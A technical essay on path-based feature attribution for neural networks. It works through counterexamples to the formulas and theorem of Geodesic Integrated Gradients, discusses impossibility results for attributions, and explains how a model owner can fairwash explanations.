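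A black pixel gets a nonzero score only if the path brightens it and then darkens it again. In the earlier example f = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), suppose x₁ is the brightness of the sky and x₂ is the brightness of a jet. The path that fully brightened the jet and later darkened it again gave x₂ all the credit. If the path brightens the jet only halfway, each variable gets 0.5. The model relies on x₂, because a bright jet would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the size of the score depends on how far the path brightens the jet.

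### The metric and the length of a path

Salek and Enguehard measure the length of a small step by how much it changes the output. For a small step δ from the point x,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ

where ∇f is the gradient written as a column of partial derivatives. The square of this change is δᵀGδ, with

G = ∇f ∇fᵀ

This matrix is the metric. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th partial derivatives. For a classifier with several classes, f is the logarithm of the probability of the class to be explained. The length of a path γ is

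L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G γ′(t)) dt = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

and the path with the smallest length is the geodesic.

If we picture the output as the height of a landscape, the length L of a path is the number of metres climbed plus the number of metres descended. Walking along a contour line adds nothing to L, however steep the hillside. Salek and Enguehard infer from the length formula that the geodesic, which they call the path of least resistance, avoids regions with large gradients as far as possible, but the formula doesn't support this. In the half-moons example, the stretch along the band has a length of |−5 + 5| = 0, so the metric doesn't penalise the kind of path that motivated the method.

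The objective ℓ behind Guided Integrated Gradients adds up the absolute values of the individual contributions, so the same stretch adds 5 + 5 = 10. L instead sums the contributions within each step before taking the absolute value, which lets contributions of opposite sign cancel.

Movement that leaves the output unchanged adds no length under G, so many paths can tie for the shortest. Salek and Enguehard discuss this problem for flat regions, where the gradient is zero and all routes have length zero. One remedy they mention is to replace G with G + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a positive number, so that ordinary distance also adds to the length. When ε is very large, distance dominates and the geodesic becomes the straight line of Integrated Gradients. They leave a formal analysis of small values of ε to future work.

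### The nearest-neighbour version

A computer cannot measure every possible path. For small problems, Salek and Enguehard restrict the search to routes through a finite set of points:

1. Collect a set of points that includes the baseline and the input. The others can come from a dataset, or the user can generate them between the two endpoints.
2. Join each point to its k nearest neighbours, measured by ordinary distance.
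3. Give each of these edges a cost equal to its length times the average norm of the gradient along it. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared partial derivatives, and it measures the overall steepness at a point.
4. Find the cheapest chain of edges from the baseline to the input with Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the cheapest route found so far.
5. Integrate the partial derivatives along each edge of the chain and add up the results for each feature.

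In symbols, the cost of the edge between points xᵢ and xⱼ is

wᵢⱼ = ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ · ∫₀¹ ‖∇f(xᵢ + t(xⱼ − xᵢ))‖ dt

A simple graph might have three points: the baseline, the input and one point off to the side. The direct edge from baseline to input has length 1 and an average gradient norm of 4, which multiplied together give a weight of 4.0. The detour has two edges of length 0.8, with average norms of 0.5 and 2, so their weights are 0.4 and 1.6, or 2.0 in total. The detour is 60 per cent longer but has half the total weight, so the algorithm selects it.

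Dijkstra's algorithm compares whole routes, unlike the greedy rule of Guided Integrated Gradients, so it will accept a high-weight edge early on if that leads to a route with a lower total weight. It can only use the points in the graph, so it finds a flat corridor only if enough of those points lie inside the corridor.

For the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard used all 10,000 points with k = 15, and every point was reachable from every other. With fewer neighbours, a graph can split into separate pieces. Their fallback is to add an edge between the closest points of two pieces, although they say raising k is better.

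Computing the edge weights requires gradients along every edge of the graph, including the many edges that the final path does not use. Enguehard's library for explaining models, time_interpret, includes this version of the method. By default it computes five gradients per edge, according to its documentation, *Attribution Methods*. With ten neighbours per point, that is 50 gradients per point, about as many as a typical run of Integrated Gradients. The computer can process these gradients in batches, but the route search requires a lot of computation beyond a few thousand inputs.

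The same library has a setting that replaces the edge cost with plain distance. The result is Enhanced Integrated Gradients in its original graph form, which keeps the path near the data but does not use the explained model to choose it. On the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard found that this method gave uneven scores to points that the network treats alike. Because both methods can use the same graph, comparing them isolates the effect of the gradient term in the edge cost.

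### A misprint in the attribution formula

The paper's formula for the final scores cannot be right as printed. For each feature, it adds up the integrals of the partial derivative over all the edges, then multiplies the sum by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's total change from baseline to input. That works on a straight line, where every feature changes at a constant rate, but on a path with bends, each edge's integral has to be multiplied by the feature's change along that edge.

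The function f = x₁x₂ shows the difference. Its partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), their integrals are 0 and ½ along the first edge and ½ and 1 along the second, for totals of ½ and 3/2. Both variables change by 1 overall, so the printed formula gives these totals as the scores. They sum to 2, although the output rises by only 1.

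If the formula uses the change along each edge, x₁ gets 0 × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0 and x₂ gets ½ × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. These scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. The published code, time_interpret's *Source code for tint.attr.geodesic_ig*, calculates the scores this way, so the error is in the printed formula, not the code. The black jets are further evidence of this. A pixel that is black in both images has a total change of zero, so the printed formula would leave the jets as blank as Integrated Gradients does.

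The paper's formula for approximating an edge's weight sums the gradient norms at the sample points, whereas the time_interpret code averages them. If every edge has the same number of sample points, this difference multiplies all the edge weights by the same factor and doesn't change the shortest path.

The paper also suggests A* as an alternative to Dijkstra's algorithm. A* speeds up the search by estimating the remaining resistance to the target, and the paper proposes using the ordinary distance as the estimate. A* is guaranteed to find the least-resistance path only if the estimate is never too high, but in a flat region the distance can be large while the remaining resistance is close to zero. The code avoids this problem by running A* without an estimate, which makes it equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm.

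### What the edge costs measure

The edge costs do not approximate lengths under the metric G. If θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction of travel, then

|∇f · γ′| = ‖∇f‖ · ‖γ′‖ · |cos θ|

The stated length L integrates the left-hand side. The edge cost omits the factor |cos θ|, so it counts the gradient's full magnitude whatever the path's direction. Salek and Enguehard drop this factor when they factor the distance between two neighbouring points out of the norm, which is valid only if the path runs parallel to the gradient.

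In the half-moons example, the stretch along the band has a gradient norm of about 14.1 and a length of about 0.71. The graph version therefore gives it an edge weight of about 10, while its length under the stated metric is 0. The graph version pushes paths out of the band and towards a short crossing because it departs from the metric.

The two measures can also disagree in the three-point graph. If the output rises steadily by 0.5 along the direct edge, that edge's stated length is 0.5, and no detour can be shorter, because every route must change the output by 0.5 in total. The graph version still takes the detour, because the detour totals 2.0 and the direct edge 4.0. When this version gives sensible scores for the half-moons, the result is evidence for penalizing overall steepness but little evidence about G.

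There is a good argument for such a penalty, because Kapishnikov and colleagues traced noise in Integrated Gradients to points where the whole gradient is large but the output hardly changes along the path. Edge costs are high at those points, even though the stated length barely grows there. But edge costs also depend on the units of the features. If one feature is a temperature, switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius changes both the distances and the gradient norms, so the path with the lowest total edge cost may change too. The stated length of a path stays the same, because the change in output along it does not depend on the units.

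Salek and Enguehard justify straight edges between neighbours by assuming that the gradient changes at a limited rate. Between two nearby points, the gradient is then almost constant, so the straight line is close to the path of least resistance. This argument relies on the edge weight rather than G, because many other routes would be equally short under G. The assumption fails for ReLU networks, including the half-moons classifier, because their gradients jump at creases. The paper gives no formal bound on the error of the graph approximation.

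### The variational version for images

Nearest neighbours are of little use for photographs. An image has so many coordinates that a graph would need an impractical number of points to contain a good route. For images, Salek and Enguehard therefore start with evenly spaced points on the straight line and move them. An energy function is meant to balance two aims: staying close to the line and keeping away from large gradients. They print it as

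E(γ) = Σᵢ ( ‖γᵢ − γᵢ⁰‖ − β‖∇f(γᵢ)‖ )

where γᵢ⁰ is the original position of the i-th point, γᵢ is its new position and β sets the balance between the two aims. The method looks for the path with the lowest energy.

Because of the minus sign, minimizing the energy favors points where the gradient is steep, which is the opposite of what the method intends. Let β = 1, and take a point on the line where the gradient norm is 1. Suppose that moving the point 0.5 in one direction takes it to a steep place with norm 5, and moving it 0.5 in the other takes it to a flat place with norm 0.2. As printed, the energy is −1 if the point stays, −4.5 at the steep place and 0.3 at the flat one, so the minimum is at the steep place. With a plus sign, the energies are 1, 5.5 and 0.7, and the minimum is at the flat place.

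A negative β would also fix the formula, but in the paper a larger β produces more avoidance, and the recommended starting value is proportional to the average gradient norm, which is positive. The intended sign is therefore clearly plus. The graph code in time_interpret does not include the variational version, so it doesn't show which sign the image experiments used.

Salek and Enguehard find low-energy paths using stochastic variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simple one. They define a distribution over paths in which a path's probability is proportional to exp(−E), so paths with lower energy are more likely. They then approximate this distribution with independent bell curves, one for each coordinate's deviation from the straight line. An optimiser adjusts the centre and width of every curve to make the approximation as close as possible.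 The centres give the new path, and the widths show how uncertain each deviation is.

The user has to choose β. If β is too small, the path stays on the straight line and the result is Integrated Gradients. If β is too large, the path strays far from the line, which adds noise and can lead to meaningless images. Salek and Enguehard report that results were stable when they varied the optimiser's step size from 0.001 to 0.1, but they lacked the computing power to tune the settings for images or run a formal sensitivity analysis.

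This energy differs from both the stated length and the edge cost. Each term depends on a single point, so the formula doesn't measure the distance between consecutive points or keep them in a smooth sequence. The energy also makes the path depend on the scale of the output. Multiplying f by 10 raises every edge cost in the graph version tenfold, so the best route stays the same. In the energy, only the gradient term rises tenfold, so the path moves further from the line unless the user adjusts β. The recommended starting value makes this worse, because β then also rises tenfold and the gradient term rises a hundredfold.

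The revised paper acknowledges that minimising the energy is not equivalent to minimising the stated length, and it calls the resulting paths heuristic approximations. It claims that these paths still avoid large gradients, which it takes to be the essential behaviour of geodesics. But G does not penalise large gradients as such. The paper's central theorem, which links geodesics to no-cancellation completeness, is about the shortest paths under G. The results on photographs all come from minimising the energy, so they are evidence about a penalty on steepness rather than about the theorem.

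The paper's description of its own paths has the same ambiguity. Salek and Enguehard plot ten sampled paths on the half-moons and describe them as turning nearly perpendicular to large gradients and as crossing steep regions as quickly as possible. A path cannot do both at once, because a step perpendicular to the gradient runs along the steep band and has zero length under G, while the quickest way across is parallel to the gradient.

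The optimiser can also move the ends of the path to nearby points with smaller gradients. The scores would then explain the difference between two images that differ slightly from the original baseline and input. To limit this, Salek and Enguehard add a term to the energy that penalises movement in the first and last tenth of the path. The penalty does not fix the endpoints exactly, so completeness with respect to the original baseline and input may hold only approximately.

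The search took about 14 minutes per image on an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre graphics processor, and about 23 hours for 100 images. On the same hardware, Integrated Gradients took about one second per image and Guided Integrated Gradients about five. Salek and Enguehard consider the search time acceptable for debugging, audits and safety reviews, but say it may rule out real-time use.

To speed up the search, they suggest starting from the path already found for a similar image, or optimising the path at low resolution and then enlarging it. A neural network could also be trained once to predict paths, which would avoid most of the computation for each image. They also propose solving the differential equation for geodesics directly, which they think could cut the computation by orders of magnitude. But the standard form of that equation requires the inverse of the metric, and G has no inverse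 when there is more than one feature. A solver would have to use something like G + εI, and its paths would then depend on the choice of ε.

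## What can be proved about least-resistance paths

Salek and Enguehard describe their main contribution as theoretical and call the graph and variational versions proofs of concept, which better solvers could replace. They introduce an axiom, no-cancellation completeness, and a theorem that a path attribution satisfies it if and only if it uses a least-resistance path, meaning a shortest path under the metric G = ∇f ∇fᵀ. Simple counterexamples show that the theorem is false in both directions.

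### The axiom and the case for it

An attribution satisfies no-cancellation completeness if

|A₁| + … + |Aₙ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|

Ordinary completeness is the same equation without the absolute values, and neither property implies the other. If the output rises by 1, the scores 2 and −1 satisfy only ordinary completeness, while −½ and −½ satisfy only the new axiom. Path attributions with fixed endpoints always satisfy ordinary completeness, so if the output changes, the new axiom only adds the requirement that no feature's score has the opposite sign to that change.

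Salek and Enguehard compare an attribution to a financial ledger. Completeness requires the entries to add up to the right total, and the new axiom also rules out hidden offsetting transactions. They argue that if the absolute scores sum to more than the change in output, the method has assigned more importance than that change warrants. They report that on the half-moons data, Geodesic Integrated Gradients met both requirements, while Integrated Gradients met only the first.

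### The theorem and its proof

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, a path attribution satisfies no-cancellation completeness if and only if its path is the geodesic under G. The theorem assumes that a geodesic exists, that f has a continuous gradient that is nonzero along the path except perhaps at isolated points, and that each feature's contribution varies continuously along the path.

The first half of the proof starts from the geodesic equation, which describes how a path must bend to be a geodesic. According to Salek and Enguehard, under G this equation forces the path to run parallel to the gradient:

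γ′(t) = λ(t) ∇f(γ(t))

where λ(t) is a number that never changes sign. The contribution of feature i at time t is then λ(t) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)². A square cannot be negative, so every contribution has the sign of λ, and so does every score. The absolute scores therefore sum to the absolute value of the total, which completeness fixes at |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The second half of the proof covers the converse. If the axiom holds, all scores have the same sign. From this, the proof concludes that each feature's contribution keeps one sign along the whole path, that the path must therefore run parallel to the gradient, and that it must then be the geodesic.

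Several of these steps fail. The standard geodesic equation cannot force the path in any particular direction, because G has no inverse. The sign of a feature's score also does not determine the sign of each contribution to it. For example, a feature that contributes 3 and later −1 has a score of 2. The paper supports the inference from score to contributions by stating, correctly, that a continuous function never changes sign if the absolute value of its integral equals the integral of its absolute value. But the axiom does not establish that these two quantities are equal. Finally, a path whose contributions all have the same sign need not be parallel to the gradient. With gradient (1, 9) and velocity (1, 1), both contributions are positive, but the two vectors point in different directions.

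The theorem could be true even if its proof is flawed, so it has to be tested separately. The examples below are not in the paper, but they use only its formulas for the scores and the length.

### Short paths and paths without cancellation

The length L of a path under G adds up every rise and fall of the output along the path, so it is at least |f(x) − f(x′)|. It equals that value exactly when the output never reverses direction, which means all paths without a reversal are equally short. If the baseline and the input lie on separate hills of the output, the output has to fall and rise again along every path, and the shortest paths are those with the least extra change in output.

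The length and the axiom deal with different kinds of cancellation. L misses features that offset each other at the same moment. The axiom adds up each feature's contributions over the whole path and then takes the absolute value, so it misses a feature that offsets itself at different moments. Neither quantity determines the other, as five paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) show:

| Function | Path | Scores | Sum of absolute scores | Length L | Change in output |
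|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Straight line | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | (t, t⁹) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | Detour through (10, 0) | (−2.3, 3.3) | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | Straight line | (2, −1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Straight past the input and back | (1, 1) | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |

For the product x₁x₂, the straight line and the curve (t, t⁹) are both shortest paths and both satisfy the axiom, but they divide the credit differently. The geodesic is therefore not unique, and the axiom gives no reason to prefer one division of credit over the other.

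The detour runs along the horizontal axis to (10, 0), then up to (10, 0.1), then back to (1, 1) along the contour x₁x₂ = 1. The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second and stays at 1 on the third, so this is also a shortest path. On the contour, x₁ contributes −ln 10, about −2.3, and x₂ contributes ln 10. If the climb starts at (M, 0) instead, the total scores are −ln M and 1 + ln M, which grow in size without limit as M increases. Large scores that cancel, the problem in the half-moons, can therefore occur on a path that is shortest under the method's own metric. The detour has corners, but a path that slows to a stop at each one is still a smooth function of time, as the theorem requires.

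In the fourth row, the partial derivatives of 2x₁ − x₂ are 2 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives the scores 2 and −1. Every path therefore violates the axiom, including the straight line, which is a shortest path. In the last row, the path is (s, s) with s = 4t − 3t², which runs past the input to (4/3, 4/3) and then returns. This path satisfies the axiom, although its length is 3.3, compared with 2 for the straight line.

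Linear functions are counterexamples to the theorem under any definition of a geodesic. For a linear function, all paths between the same endpoints give the same scores, so either every path satisfies the axiom or none does. Because the theorem says that the geodesics are exactly the paths that satisfy the axiom, it would make every path a geodesic for x₁ + x₂ and no path a geodesic for 2x₁ − x₂.

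One direction can be proved using the objective ℓ of Kapishnikov and colleagues instead of the metric. Because ℓ takes the absolute value of each contribution before summing, it is at least as large as both L and the sum of the absolute scores. If ℓ equals |f(x) − f(x′)|, the path is therefore a shortest path under G and also satisfies the axiom. The equality holds when no feature's contribution ever opposes the overall change in output.

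### Paths that run parallel to the gradient

The first half of the proof holds for any path that runs parallel to the gradient without turning back, which makes it a curve of steepest ascent or descent. This gives a weaker theorem, that if such a curve joins the baseline to the input, it is one of the shortest paths under G and satisfies no-cancellation completeness. The converse fails, because the curve (t, t⁹) satisfies the axiom for the product without running parallel to the gradient.

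Few pairs of endpoints meet this condition. For 2x₁ − x₂, the line of steepest ascent from (0, 0) runs in the direction (2, −1). It passes through (1, −0.5), where the scores of 2 and 0.5 sum to the change of 2.5, but it misses (1, 1). For the product, the steepest curves have the form x₁² − x₂² = c. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is one of them, but the curve through (1, 2) crosses the vertical axis at √3 and misses the baseline. In general, a smooth function has only one steepest curve through any point where the gradient is not zero, and that curve is practically certain to miss a given photograph with 150,528 coordinates.

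On a steepest curve, each feature's contribution is proportional to its squared derivative, so each feature gets the same share of every change in the output as it does under IDGI. A user who wants all scores to have the same sign can therefore use IDGI along any path where the output never reverses direction, without finding a geodesic.

### Whether a feature may oppose the output

In the example f = 2x₁ − x₂, the second feature opposes the output. Moving x₂ from 1 back to 0 at the input raises the output from 1 to 2, so a score of −1 is correct by the causal definition. A complete attribution that also satisfied the new axiom would have to give both features scores of zero or more, such as (1, 0) or (½, ½), neither of which shows that x₂ lowers the output.

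No attribution method, path-based or not, can satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and no-cancellation completeness for all functions. Completeness and the dummy axiom require scores of (2, 0) for the function 2x₁ and (0, −1) for −x₂. Linearity then requires (2, −1) for their sum, and those scores violate no-cancellation completeness.

Negative scores also appear in explanations of real networks. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. For one active molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction score, and all other pairs together for −3 per cent. At least one of those other pairs must have had a negative score, which the axiom rules out for a positive prediction measured against a baseline near zero. The researchers do not report altering the molecule to check whether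 that pair lowers the output, so the example shows only that a standard method gave it a negative score.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that attributions need both signs, because a network's output can rise or fall from its baseline. To repair the claim about path methods, they added a milder axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which excludes negative scores only when moving features towards the input never lowers the output. Every method with monotone paths satisfies it, including Integrated Gradients. The axiom permits x₂'s score of −1 in 2x₁ − x₂.

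Salek and Enguehard are nevertheless right that offsetting scores can mislead. Someone auditing the half-moons classifier would read scores of −5 and 5 as strong evidence against and for the class, when they come only from the path's direction. These scores violate the axiom, but so do the correct scores for 2x₁ − x₂.

A better test would measure how much cancellation a different path could avoid. For 2x₁ − x₂, the straight line has ℓ = 3, the lowest of any path, so none of its cancellation is avoidable. In the half-moons, a path that crosses the steep band directly avoids most of the cancellation. Minimising ℓ therefore fits the ledger analogy better than minimising L, although computing the minimum exactly is infeasible for a large network. Minimising ℓ also doesn't always select a single path, since for the product every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has ℓ = 1.

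### The degenerate metric

G is degenerate, meaning that some movements have zero length. Salek and Enguehard regard this as an advantage in flat regions, because a path can cross them in any direction without adding length. They add that well-trained classifiers have a nonzero gradient along most of the path.

But G is also degenerate where the gradient is large. Even where the gradient is largest, a path through the space of 224 by 224 pixel colour images can move in 150,527 independent directions without adding length. The detour in the product example follows a contour where the gradient is never zero, and the geodesic is not unique there either.

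Under the suggested remedy, G + εI, the length of a path is the distance travelled over a surface whose height is the model's output and whose horizontal distances are multiplied by √ε. Moving along a contour therefore no longer has zero length. For the product, this surface is a saddle with negative curvature everywhere, so any two points have exactly one shortest path between them. Swapping the two coordinates must leave the shortest path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) unchanged, so that path is the diagonal and each variable gets ½.

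The regularised metric solves the uniqueness problem in this example, but the theorem still fails. Salek and Enguehard expect it to hold approximately for small ε. The graph of 2x₁ − x₂ is a plane, however, so the shortest path is a straight line whatever the value of ε. The absolute scores therefore sum to 3 for every ε, while the output changes by 1.

### Symmetry

The symmetry axiom applies to interchangeable features with equal values. Lerma and Lucas proved that a strictly monotone path satisfies the axiom for every function only if the two features' values stay equal along the whole path. Their theorem concerns a path chosen before the function is known. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that other paths may satisfy the axiom for a particular function, and that in practice users always explain a particular function.

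Salek and Enguehard use this reasoning for their own method. Every point of a curved space has normal coordinates around it, in which the geodesics from that point are straight lines. They argue that if the function treats features i and j alike, a geodesic from the baseline has equal velocities in both coordinates, so the two features stay equal along the path and get equal scores.

Normal coordinates require a metric with an inverse, so the argument does not apply to G. The product is a counterexample because it is symmetric, yet (t, t⁹) is a shortest path and gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A valid argument requires the shortest path to be unique. Swapping the two coordinates of a shortest path gives another path with the same length and endpoints. If there is only one shortest path, the swap must leave it unchanged, so its two coordinates are equal at every point.

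Under G + εI, this argument works for the product but not for every symmetric function. If a steep hump blocks the diagonal, there may be two mirror-image shortest paths, one on each side of the hump, and choosing one can give the two features different scores. Averaging over both paths would restore symmetry. The graph version does not guarantee symmetry either, because the available points on one side of the diagonal may not mirror those on the other.

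### Linearity and the other axioms

Salek and Enguehard claim that their method keeps all the axioms of Integrated Gradients, relying on the 2017 paper's statement that path methods in general satisfy all of them except symmetry. But in that paper, as in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's definition, the path depends on the baseline and the input, not on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues are more careful about Guided Integrated Gradients, claiming only a subset of the axioms and leaving additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models, for further study.

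Completeness does carry over if the endpoints are fixed, and so does the dummy axiom, because a feature on which the function does not depend has a zero derivative everywhere. Implementation invariance carries over if the method chooses its path using only the function's values and gradients. Linearity does not. Consider these functions:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂

g = x₂ − x₁

f + g = x₂ + x₁x₂

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Suppose the graph version uses only the four corners of the unit square and joins each to its two nearest neighbours. The edges are then the four sides, which give two routes from the baseline to the input. For f, the route that raises x₁ first has resistance 2.96 and the route that raises x₂ first has resistance 3.58, so the method raises x₁ first and gives the scores (1, 1). For f + g, the two variables swap roles, so the method raises x₂ first and again gives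 (1, 1). The function g is linear and gets (−1, 1) on either route.

The method gives f + g scores of (1, 1), but linearity requires (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). It would have given (0, 2) if it had kept the path it chose for f. Guided Integrated Gradients also violates linearity on these functions. It gives (2, 0) for f and (0, 2) for f + g, but linearity requires (1, 1) for f + g.

Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for functions with continuous gradients, any method with completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity is an average over monotone paths, with weights that do not depend on the function. A method that always picks a monotone path has all of these properties except possibly linearity. It can therefore be linear only if some fixed average over monotone paths matches its scores on every model, in which case adapting the path to the model has no advantage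 over using that average.

The loss affects a common use of attributions, which is explaining why a classifier scored one label above another, such as "jet" above "bird". With Integrated Gradients, a user can subtract the attributions for "bird" from those for "jet" to get the attributions for the difference between the two outputs. If each label has its own path, the subtraction still gives the right total, but the individual attributions may differ from those computed directly for the difference in outputs.

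A shortest path under G can also violate sensitivity. The earlier path for x₁(1 − x₂), which raises x₂ and later lowers it again, is an example. It is one of the shortest paths because the output never falls along it. Its absolute scores sum to 1, the change in output, so it also satisfies no-cancellation completeness.

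## What any path attribution can and cannot reveal

Some limits on path attributions hold for every path. The simplest limit appears when the model has only one input feature, so there is no credit to divide among features.

### One feature, every path

For a function of one variable, the path integral depends only on the endpoints:

A = ∫₀¹ f′(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt = f(x) − f(x′)

If the path overshoots the input and comes back, the extra contributions cancel. Consider three functions with baseline 0 and input 2:

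- f(x) = x, with slope 1 at the input
- f(x) = 3x − x², with slope −1 at the input
- f(x) = 2 − 2 ReLU(1 − x), with slope 0 at the input

Each function is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so x gets a score of 2 on every path. But a small increase in x from its input value raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The gradient at the end of the path would distinguish the three cases, but the integral combines it with the gradients from the rest of the path.

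The score does correctly answer another question. In all three cases, resetting x to its baseline value lowers the output by 2.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a general theorem. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves by at most δ from its value in the input. The user chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attributions.

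The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness. The second, which they call linearity, is weaker than the linearity axiom. It applies only to models without interactions, which are sums of one-variable functions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For such a model, the score of feature j must equal the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over subsets of the other features.

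The setting must also meet two conditions. First, feature j must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and its baseline value must be more than δ away. If the baseline is a distribution, some of it must lie that far away. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either hypothesised behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition when the hypothesised behaviours are piecewise linear.

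Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's success by specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

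The proof constructs models that depend only on feature j. Near the input, each model can follow any function g. To give the feature a chosen score φ, we set the output at the baseline to g(xⱼ) − φ and connect it to g with a straight line. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions, and no rule that uses only the attributions can tell them apart.

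The result applies to three tasks that people use attributions for:

- Local sensitivity: deciding whether the output responds to very small changes in a feature.
- Recourse: deciding whether someone should raise or lower a feature, such as their credit score, to get a better outcome.
- Spurious features: deciding whether the output changes when a feature that ought not to matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray, is perturbed.

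The plain gradient always succeeds at the first task if the changes are small enough. Path attributions can fail even then, because their scores also depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

### Whether model-chosen paths escape

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to Guided Integrated Gradients and Geodesic Integrated Gradients, even though both violate the linearity axiom because their paths depend on the model. The theorem requires only the weaker property that, in a model without interactions, the score of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). Every exact path integral with fixed endpoints has this property, because the partial derivative with respect to xⱼ in such a model depends only on xⱼ, which makes the score the same on any path.

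The least-resistance search for images may shift the endpoints slightly, so that completeness holds only approximately and the theorem no longer applies exactly. The problem largely remains, because the scores still approximate a difference between two outputs. IDGI, which divides each step's credit in proportion to squared derivatives, lacks the weaker linearity property but still fails on the same examples. When only one feature affects the output, IDGI gives it all the credit, so that feature's score is again f(x) − f(x′).

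### Typical models and trained networks

Because a worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and n is at least 2. They state that, for an input of 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline distribution lies between ½ and 1.

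The proof also requires the baseline values to average zero, though this is not listed as a condition. If they do not, the bound can fail. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the score is positive when a > 0.56 and the slope is positive when a > 0.5, so the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ about 31 per cent of the time. So the error rate depends heavily on the baseline, even for a simple family of models.

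They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

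Integrated Gradients does poorly on the recourse test partly because the test assumes that a high score means raising the feature raises the output. But the score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is negative when the feature lies below its baseline. For f(x) = x, with baseline 0 and input −1, the score is −1, although raising x raises the output. Dividing by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would correct the sign for a linear model. One of the two baselines used for the tables was the mean of the data, so many features lay below it. The other set every feature to its minimum, which avoids the problem, and generally gave better results, though often still close to chance.

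In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel. Near-chance performance on small changes to one pixel doesn't show whether a region's total score predicts what happens when the whole region changes.

### Features that always move together

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every example. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give the same output for every realistic input. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every path gives scores of (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. Each pair is correct for its function, because changing x₁ alone affects f but not g.

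No test on realistic data could distinguish these models. Changing x₁ alone produces an off-manifold input such as (0, 1). Whether a model causally relies on a feature therefore depends partly on its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so no attribution method can determine this from the model's behaviour on the data alone.

This dependence remains even when the path follows the data. Here the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the data manifold, yet the scores for f and g are opposite. At each point on the line, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ measures the effect of a step off the manifold. When a path stays on the manifold, the total change at each step depends only on the model's behaviour there, but how that change is divided between features can still depend on the model's behaviour off the manifold.

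### Changing the scores without changing the predictions

Someone who controls the model can exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model's score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes.

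For a man, coded as 1, with a rescaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, the original model's scores against a baseline of zero are 0.9 for gender and 0.05 for income. The altered model's scores are 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. Gender's raw score is unchanged, but if we rescale the absolute scores to sum to 1, as Anders and colleagues do for their charts, its share falls from 95 to 0.2 per cent.

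Choosing a different path doesn't help, because the score before the final squashing step is linear, so all paths give the same attributions. IDGI makes the problem worse by giving gender less than a millionth of the credit. Adding the attributions for income and taxes helps, since their total is still 0.05, but an auditor has to know that the two belong together.

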